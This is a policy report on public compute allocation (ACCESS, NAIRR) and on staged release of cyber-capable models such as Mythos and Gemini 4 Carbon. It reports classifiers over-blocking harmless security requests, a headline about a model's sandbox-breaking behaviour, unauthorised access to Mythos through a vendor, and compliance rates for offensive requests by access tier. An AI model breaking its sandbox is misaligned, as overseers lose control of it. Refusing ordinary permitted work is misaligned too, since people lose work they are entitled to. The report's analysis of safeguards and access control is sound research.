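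Accelerate is the first level with a review panel, which reads a three-page proposal. Researchers can get at most 3 million credits over the lifetime of a single research grant, and anyone who needs more must apply for Maximize. Maximize has no general upper limit and awards time on named machines instead of credits. At this level, the scientist would write up to ten pages, plus up to five on how fast her software runs and how well it uses more processors. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* gives two grounds for rejection: omitting those measurements, and failing to describe what other computers the applicant could use. Most reductions and refusals happen because applicants have not justified the amount they ask for.

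A committee of volunteer experts reviews Maximize requests twice a year. If a funding agency has already reviewed the science, the committee judges only whether the methods, planned experiments and use of the machines make sense. It also ignores how much computing time is available. If its recommendations far exceed the supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. This is better than cutting raw requests by the same percentage, because reviewers have already checked the calculations and an inflated request is less likely to win extra time.

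A Maximize award normally lasts 12 months, and the scientist can apply to renew it each year with a report on her work. She forfeits any unused hours, and a large unused balance may reduce her next award. This rule returns idle time to the pool, but it also gives her a reason to run jobs before the year ends, even if they aren't useful. The users who wrote loops to keep their dedicated machines busy did something similar.

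The programme has not always been short of computing time. ACCESS (2024) reported that 90 projects in one Maximize round received 90% of their requests on average, and that there was room for more. This is weak evidence of conditions in late 2026, because ACCESS reports that AI-related project activity rose 900% between the programme's launch in September 2022 and June 2026. There can also be a shortage of the newest GPUs even when the average across all machines is high.

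### The national AI resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) takes only projects with an AI component. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and more than 25 private and non-profit partners, which contribute chips, data, software and access to models.

A standard research request takes up to three pages, and researchers can submit one at any time. At least two reviewers consider how well it fits the pilot's priorities, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the plan is feasible, and whether the project needs the amount requested. A committee with a representative of every provider then matches the selected projects to machines or services. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to expect an award notice within three months and setup to take another one to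 three weeks. The wait seems to have grown since the call that opened in May 2024, when *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne national laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), promised a decision by the end of the month on anything submitted by the 15th.

The pilot's original research route did not offer small initial awards. Dahan and colleagues list common mistakes in proposals, including giving no evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale and not showing how it calculated its request. A researcher with no machine to practise on could hardly provide that evidence or calculation. The pilot has since added start-up projects, which let a team test one resource for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form and get a review within two weeks.

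| Route | Size of award | Length | Who decides | Decision time | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Length of grant, or 12 months | Staff and machine operators | Usually within 2 weeks | 2026 |
| ACCESS Discover | Up to 1.5 million credits | Length of grant, or 12 months | Staff and machine operators | Usually within 2 weeks | 2026 |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Up to 3 million credits | Length of grant, or 12 months | Review panel and machine operators | Usually within 2 weeks | 2026 |
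| ACCESS Maximize | No general limit | 12 months | Review panel, then staff and operators if supply is short | About 6 weeks after a window closes | 2026 |
| NAIRR start-up | One resource, for testing | Up to 3 months | Pilot reviewers | Within 2 weeks | January 2026 |
| NAIRR research | Amount the applicant can justify | Up to 12 months | Reviewers, then a committee of providers | Within 3 months | January 2026 |

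NAIRR is now changing from a pilot into a permanent service. Bruch (2026) describes a $35 million NSF award over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a single portal, support users and coordinate the providers. Its $7 million a year is an administrative budget, so agencies, universities and companies still have to supply the chips. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

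### Three hard cases

Graduated allocation suits newcomers best, provided they have an eligible employer. Researchers can get an Explore award without a publication record or a grant, but ACCESS allows those without a grant only one project, while a researcher with four grants can have four. A rule change that followed an NSF notice of July 2025 excludes people who are retired, self-employed or otherwise unaffiliated, whatever their record. Checking for an institutional email address is quick and helps ACCESS keep out people whom security rules exclude, but it is a poor test of whether someone can use computing resources well.

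The tiers work badly for a project that needs one very large run. A small award followed by a progress report may show that the code works, but it won't produce a usable model. ACCESS allows researchers to go straight to Maximize, but only in set application windows. A team that became ready on 1 August 2026 had just missed one, and would have to wait until 15 December to apply and until 1 April 2027 to start. The formula for shortages also cuts large awards most, and a training run that stops at 80% may yield a model too weak to answer the research question. It would make more sense to grant such requests in full or refuse them.

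A large run needs enough nodes (the linked computers in a supercomputer) at the same time, as well as enough total hours. An award of 470,000 node-hours could mean 1,000 nodes for about 20 days or 50 nodes for more than a year. ACCESS applicants can add a page about special scheduling needs, but the review committee doesn't have to read it, because it is meant for the staff who run the machine.

Some countries and agencies handle large projects separately from the start. The US Department of Energy has a programme for them called INCITE. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge laboratory's computing centre, reports that Brant Robertson of the University of California, Santa Cruz received 470,000 node-hours on the Frontier supercomputer through INCITE to study the gas between galaxies. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) sets a minimum size for requests in its yearly competition and lets smaller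 users take spare capacity without competing. This saves reviewers from reading hundreds of small proposals, but a small user with a deadline may find no spare capacity in time.

Start-ups pose a different difficulty because, unlike academics, they succeed by selling products rather than by publishing. ACCESS admits companies and favours small firms with strong research, a government research grant or a university partner, but it requires them to publish their work and does not support confidential projects. The NAIRR call on Argonne's page admitted start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, and NAIRR also requires users to make their results openly available. These conditions protect the public's interest in what it pays for, but they exclude most of what a start-up would want to do, because a firm that publishes its only valuable model has little left to sell.

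A separate pool for companies would avoid asking one panel to rank a cancer study against a business plan, but it would need its own conditions. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore attaching conditions to users' access so that private firms do not capture most of the value. Requiring companies to share later revenue or provide a useful service to public bodies might work, though either condition would be harder to enforce than a duty to publish.

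### Who actually received the compute

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that use of NSF's shared computing systems remains concentrated, even though ACCESS has reached more than 2,000 institutions in all 50 US states. From 2014 to 2023, R1 universities, those with the highest level of research activity, accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three quarters of the computing time.

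These figures are a weak test of the present tiers because ACCESS only replaced an older programme, XSEDE, in September 2022. White, DeLeon and colleagues, who analysed usage over the same ten years, count only the last 16 months as ACCESS, so more than 85% of the period belongs to XSEDE. The figures also lack a natural benchmark. R1 universities employ many of the people who do this research, so an even split between institutions would be a strange target. A better test would compare each group's share of computing time with its share of the researchers who need it.

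By June 2026, ACCESS had given 58,952 users across 208 fields of science access to an allocation, and it had twice as many projects and lead researchers as XSEDE. These figures don't show whether the fields had similar shares or a handful used nearly everything. For the NAIRR pilot, Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states during the first two and a half years, while NSF reports more than 800 research projects. Neither total shows how many chips went to small colleges or what happened to the applicants who were turned away.

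Simpler application forms can't remove all the advantages of rich universities. A researcher with a grant can skip the scientific part of ACCESS's review, can hold more projects and, if the grant is from NSF, has priority when computing time runs short. Allen and Taufer report that NSF grants became harder to win in the 2025 financial year, when the funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. They also found that, across 146 R1 universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that NSF singles out for extra help, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. ACCESS saves everyone time by not repeating another agency's review, but any bias in who gets grants then carries over into who gets compute.

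CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) describes NSF's newest plan, which would fund up to ten regional hubs, each with $4 million to $12 million over five years, to bring smaller institutions and community colleges into AI research. The money pays mainly for coordination and training, and the colleges' partners in business, philanthropy and local government have to secure the computing power. This could work well in a state with a large technology company or a governor willing to fund computing, but a poorer state may end up with well-trained faculty and little computing power.

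### Chips, vouchers or access to models

Governments also disagree about what to hand out. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They sort national programmes by what public money buys.

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, began in 2018 and provides large general-purpose machines that researchers can use across national borders. The machines can serve both climate scientists and people training language models, but supporting both risks leaving too little money for each. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) provides machines built for AI, which suit AI research better, including research on safety. Users whose work doesn't suit that hardware can't get access to a general-purpose machine through the same scheme. The IndiaAI mission includes vouchers, which recipients spend with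 commercial providers. Vouchers particularly suit small firms because the firms can start with whatever the market already offers.

A government that buys chips can decide who uses them for as long as they last. But public bodies have to specify a machine before they know what researchers will need, and hardware ages. In January 2026, the federally supported machines open to NAIRR users included about 1,360 Nvidia H100-class chips and 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. These machines also serve other programmes. By comparison, Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips.

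This difference in scale limits what public chips can be used for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated early in the pilot that all the compute NAIRR had allocated would probably be enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old. Public chips are still useful for training smaller models, testing methods and examining models whose weights are available. According to a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, so even a modest award can make a large difference.

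Cloud vouchers spare the government from choosing hardware, and let a researcher rent a newer chip as soon as a provider offers it. In the United States, CloudBank makes awards in dollars through both ACCESS and NAIRR. ACCESS's *CloudBank* lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as the available clouds. But a voucher in dollars leaves the recipient exposed to price changes. The rise in Blackwell rental prices in early 2026 cut the hours that $10,000 could buy from about 3,640 to 2,450. A researcher with an award in chip-hours would have lost no computing time. Davies and Vipra add that vouchers do not reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

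Donations are cheaper for taxpayers than either. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and companies' in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. But companies can stop giving. By January 2026, the cloud services that Nvidia, Amazon and Google had offered through NAIRR were on pause, while IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park were still providing theirs. A programme that has to plan several years of research needs some capacity that sponsors can't withdraw.

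The third option is access to companies' finished models. NAIRR's list in January included Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies also run their own schemes. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) identified ten routes to advanced AI that were open to academic or non-profit researchers on 19 September, six of them run by developers. Most offer credits or user accounts, and Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientific groups. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last. A university may also have to approve the tool before its researchers can use their award.

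Model access is the only one of the three that lets an ordinary laboratory use the most capable systems, which no public programme could afford to train. It is probably more useful than a few hundred hours on a chip to a biologist who wants help reading papers or writing code. It is much less useful to someone studying why a model behaves as it does, because that work often requires the weights. A researcher who relies on a company's service may also be unable to repeat an experiment after the company changes or retires the model.

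Companies also have a conflict of interest, because every provider has a representative on NAIRR's matching committee and so they help decide which projects use their services. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners only if they request government-funded machines alone. A researcher who requests a company's own model in order to expose its flaws must therefore let the company see the plan first. Many companies may welcome such work, but a public programme should not depend on their goodwill. The programme could buy credits at the normal price and distribute them itself.

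The case for funding some public chips is therefore strongest for research that needs control over the model, even if vouchers or credits would satisfy most users. US funding for sharing those chips is uncertain. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer question whether whatever follows will still serve computing research outside AI.

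## Staged release: opening a model step by step

In a staged release, the developer opens a model to one group, then to successively larger ones, and decides before each expansion whether to go ahead. A gate is the condition that must be met before the next group gets access. Public compute programmes show similar caution when they give a newcomer a small award and decide later whether to give more.

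Several other arrangements look much like staged release from outside, because in each some people have a model that others want. Tiered access sets lasting differences in what each class of user may do. In a commercial preview, a company lets some customers try an unfinished product, mostly to find bugs and attract interest. Google did this in November 2026 with "swarm", a feature that hands one request to a team of AI agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*. A developer may also withhold a model permanently, from everyone or from everyone outside a fixed group.

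A release is staged if the developer has stated both the next stage and a gate, the condition for moving to it. For example, a developer might promise to admit hospitals once outside testers have tried for a month to break its safeguards and failed. A developer that promises wider access "in due course" has named a next stage but no gate, so nobody can tell whether the developer is late.

### From GPT-2 to hosted models

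OpenAI made the idea well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged the release by model size and not by user, since anybody could download each version the day it appeared. Two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model in August, so delaying the last stage prevented very little.

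Each of those steps was final. Once people have copied a file of weights, the developer can't recall it, improve its safeguards or see what anyone does with it. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests. Toby Shevlane named this approach structured access in a 2022 paper, and it makes staging by user practical. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off its public model Fable 5 on the US government's orders and later restored it, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

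Even hosted access is only partly reversible. A user keeps any exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) that the model wrote before the developer closed the account, and a rival keeps the answers it collected to train a copy. Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can use it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, because many people lack the computing power and expertise to run a model they may freely download.

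### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Both groups could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

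Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were therefore worth up to 25 times the donations to help people deal with the results. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

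Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model in its Opus series. Glasswing narrowly passes the test for staged release. Anthropic named a next stage and a condition for reaching it, but it did not specify how good the safeguards had to be, and it would decide for itself when they were good enough.

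At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic let them share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They still had to follow responsible disclosure, which means giving the software's owner time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This spread some of the benefit without letting anyone else use the model, but The Next Web points out that the same 40 to 50 organisations still saw everything first.

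On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement, estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so 200 partners were a very small first stage.

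Anthropic wrote that day that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 used classifiers (programs that screen each request) to pass questions about cyber security, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

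In early June, Anthropic said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It then released the model by giving up some of the precision. That was a reasonable trade for the many customers who never ask about hacking, and they got the new model nine weeks after Glasswing began. The decision also shows how much room a developer has to reinterpret a release condition that it alone defines.

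Anthropic then shared the results of the blocked capabilities more widely. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot instruct the model themselves, for example to write an attack. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software.

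### What the model found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic published the report on 22 May, well within the 90 days, in a second instalment of *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

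Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table tracks those 6,202.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
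| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 |

Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a check, and 175 of the 530 were sent without a human check. The counts still fall steeply from row to row. About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of those reported to them.

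Anthropic gave three reasons. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day window before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

By November the earliest reports were long past 90 days, so the first reason was much weaker. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings, which the security company VulnCheck has followed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 recorded fixes.

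The repair rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966 findings) means little because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. In September the ledger marked 2,096 as reported, so there was roughly one fix for every ten reports. The ledger is also a poor measure of repair speed, since Anthropic did not update it between 22 May and the start of September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The public record therefore covers the part of Glasswing where one would expect repair to be slowest.

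### The argument for a head start

The main argument for releasing a dangerous model in stages is that defenders should have it before attackers do. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, a similar scheme, promises trusted partners "a critical head start against cyber threats". Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Releasing the model widely now would do more harm than releasing it later.
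2. Early users can repair a large share of the flaws in the meantime.
3. The developer can confine access to those users.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of the delay and of the advantage that early users gain.
5. The restriction will end.

### Would a later release be safer?

Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's previous best model at turning software flaws into attacks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that it produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in Firefox, where the earlier model had managed two. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws, and that Mythos Preview could make an attack possible within minutes or hours of a flaw's discovery. CyberScoop, a trade outlet, cites a joint report in which three security organisations say defenders are "likely to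 be overwhelmed" in the near term.

One objection to holding Mythos back is that attackers already had many of its capabilities. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If so, holding Mythos back protected less than Anthropic suggested. The objection is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, and the jump from two attacks to 181 was in exploitation.

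A delay also helps only if something improves before the capability spreads by other routes. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight model trailed by six or seven months on cyber tasks suggests a similar interval. So an immediate, unguarded release in April would probably have been worse than a guarded one in June. Whether the world was safer by the end of the year depends on how much people had repaired by then.

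### When repair is the bottleneck

Here is an invented example. A collection of widely used programs contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new model can find. Early users find 100 a week between them, and maintainers can repair 10 a week. If N is the number of flaws, F the number found each week and R the number that maintainers can repair each week, the last repair comes after

max(N/F, N/R) weeks.

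With these numbers, that is max(10, 100), or 100 weeks. The table shows what happens if the developer doubles the number of finders or someone doubles the repair capacity, and how many flaws are still open when a rival releases a similar model in week 30.

| Invented case | All found | All repaired | Still open in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 found and 10 repaired a week | Week 10 | Week 100 | 700 |
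| Twice the finders | Week 5 | Week 100 | 700 |
| Twice the repair capacity | Week 10 | Week 50 | 400 |

When repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, adding finders doesn't shorten the dangerous period. The list of known, unrepaired flaws also grows faster, and anyone who steals it can attack without having to search for flaws. More finders can still help if they sort the flaws so that maintainers repair the worst ones first. They also help where finding is the slower step, as was normal in software security before these models.

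The open-source results look much like the invented case. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that the security vendor Tuskira counted about 25 reported flaws and 1.5 credited repairs a day over the first nine weeks. Tuskira calls the reported flaws verified, which is probably too generous, since Anthropic says it passed on 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request. The repair figure is likely too low, because some fixes are made without an announcement. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap of about 16 to one.

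A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. Companies have to test each patch first, because it can break something that used to work. Tuskira estimates three to five months between a private report and a repaired system at an ordinary company. For part of that time, the flaw may be public while the company is still running the old code.

False alarms also use up maintainers' scarce time. In April Schneier on Security complained that Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code. The May figures partly filled this gap, and Anthropic's reported rate of true positives has since risen to 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts that number because the ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, which a vast number of programs use to transfer data, declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. One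 project is a small sample, but it shows that a security firm and a maintainer can disagree about which bugs are worth the maintainer's time.

Owners who repair their own code do much better. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla's 271 fixes and a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches fit the same pattern. The evidence that early users can repair a lot is therefore strong for companies with their own engineers, but weak for the open-source projects those companies also depend on.

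This makes the 25-to-one split between credits and donations look backwards. The new $35 million fund is meant for repair, but it too consists of credits, which a tired volunteer cannot use to pay a second maintainer. Anthropic may have found a better answer in October, when it used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* says that after Anthropic's report, the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. Such a change protects against every undiscovered flaw in that code, so maintainers don't have to repair them one by one.

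### Keeping the model in

The restrictions on access to Mythos failed at least once, early on. Just Security reports that a group gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can cut off such access once it notices, which it could not do if someone had stolen the weights.

The risk of a leak grows as each stage admits more partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance per year of leaking access to an outsider, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200 partners, it is 87%. A developer that wants to admit thousands of organisations can't expect to prevent every leak, so it has to make each one less damaging.

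Letting customers receive Mythos's findings without controlling the model limits what a thief can do with a customer's access. Someone who steals a Claude Security login can learn about the flaws in one company's code but can't use the model to attack a power station. Confinement doesn't have to be perfect, because a head start survives one small intrusion if the intruders are few and Anthropic catches them quickly. It would not survive the release of a copy of the weights on the open internet.

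### What the delay costs, and who pays

Most people waited nine weeks for a model of this class, which is a modest drawback. The advantage to organisations with early access is a more serious concern. A security firm with Mythos could offer its clients something that its competitors could not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

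Just Security's main concern is schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences or that run old systems nobody writes patches for. They may end up moving to services run by the few large companies that had early access to the model. Those services might well be safer, but more of the world's security would then depend on a handful of firms. European governments also asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

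Schneier on Security argues that the early users lack some of the expertise needed. Models are best at the widely used software that fills their training data, and the makers of that software got access first. Medical devices and industrial controls need specialists, and an attacker with that expertise could use the model to probe systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't understand. Fifty companies can't supply the missing knowledge, so Schneier on Security suggests structured access for academics and specialists in those fields.

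Anthropic's June expansion addressed some of this criticism by adding hospitals and water and power utilities. The new disclosure rules also helped outsiders, at least those with staff who could act on a warning, but neither change gave outsiders any say.

The benefit of the delay is uncertain because nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented. By 9 November VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them, or under 0.5%, compared with a historical rate of 5% or 6%. The low rate could mean that repairs arrived in time, or equally that the flaws are new and attackers haven't got round to them. A delay of a few months still looks justified, because it did little harm and one serious attack on a bank or a hospital network could easily have done more. The case for a longer restriction is much less clear, since insiders'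 advantage keeps growing after the easiest repairs are done.

### Does the restriction end? Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Staged release became tiered access on 6 October, when Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three access levels in its expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the levels apply to its current models and to "new models moving forward". Organisations can apply, and Anthropic intends to admit more of them, but it has not stated any condition for removing the levels.

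The models released on 9 November follow this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos again share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. Fable refuses to write exploits or do penetration testing (a rehearsed attack on a system with its owner's consent), and Opus 4.8 handles those requests instead. Business customers can get Mythos's findings through Claude Security without joining the programme.

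*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. Ordinary users therefore gain some access with each version, as the classifiers get better at distinguishing worried administrators from attackers, but there is no later stage at which the remaining blocks will be lifted for them.

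A permanent tier may be justified, but not by the need for a head start, which is by definition temporary. Anthropic would have to argue that some abilities will always be too dangerous to give to strangers. It could also argue that each new model reopens the gap. Mozilla's experience offers some support for this second argument. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. If every generation needs its own head start, people who are always in the last group will feel permanently restricted, even if each restriction is temporary.

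Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a clearer case of staged release. On 28 October Google gave it to some cyber defenders, with other partners in its Fairwind programme to follow. Google would widen access after gathering feedback and refining the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). This sets a condition for the next stage, but Google gave no date and, like Anthropic, left itself to judge when the condition is met. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* reports that the previous model, Argon, went from restricted access on 30 September to general access for developers on 13 October.

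Carbon took about as long. Roughly two weeks after the launch, Google opened it to paying developers and businesses and to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan, AI Ultra. The Free Press Journal found it unclear whether cheaper plans would ever include it, so customers on those plans have no stated condition or date for access. Security professionals can still apply separately through Fairwind, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*.

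Two weeks is long enough to learn from trusted users that a safeguard is badly tuned. Maintainers took about that long to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but Tuskira allows three to five months for a fix to reach an ordinary company's systems. The interval will have to be several times longer if Google wants it to provide a head start on repairs as well as a test of its safeguards.

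## Eligibility: who is allowed in early

Whoever releases a model in stages has to decide who gets access first. They can invite selected organisations, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing and as the US government does with trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. They can publish a standard, such as holding a professional certificate, and admit every applicant who meets it. Or they can verify an applicant's identity and purpose and then unlock one capability, such as writing exploits.

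An allocator that writes its own list can consider how much damage would follow if attackers got into a given organisation, but it can't invite organisations it has never heard of. With a published standard, applicants the allocator doesn't know can come forward, and they can judge beforehand whether applying is worthwhile. But the standard tests only what a document can prove, so it admits a dishonest firm with the right certificate and excludes a skilled amateur who lacks one. Verification catches false names and implausible stories, but it can't predict what an applicant will want next year or whether an employee will sell the login.

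### How Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners

Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June could be catastrophic. Many were vendors of software that governments and other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

That criterion measures the harm an attack would do, not whether the organisation can repair the flaws the model finds. Millions of people may depend on a water utility that has to wait for its software supplier to change the code. Including vendors was therefore sensible, as was Anthropic's plan to prioritise maintainers of critical open-source software in later rounds, alongside infrastructure providers and safety testers.

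Outsiders could not have applied the criterion, because it depended on Anthropic's own estimate of how many people an attack would affect. An organisation left off such a list may never receive a decision or any reasons it could respond to.

### Proving identity and purpose

OpenAI started its programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added levels for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak Access, has had two levels, Blue and Red, since August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October. The table shows the terms at the start of December.

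| Level | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Identity, intended use, risk |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled research on flaws | The same factors; the GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Much the same as Blue | Identity, description of the work, basic account security |
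| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Professional record, background checks, tighter security |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic comes closest to a published standard at the Red Team level. It accepts any one of several credentials from an established testing firm, including a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

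OpenAI lists factors it considers, including the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An applicant can't easily tell how it would score on that factor. OpenAI also states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

How much help users can get with offensive work depends heavily on their access level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0%. The test measured how often the models complied, not the quality of their answers.

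In August OpenAI announced both Blue and Red for approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Blue no longer reduces refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an independent researcher's approval mainly helps with older ones.

### Refusal and removal

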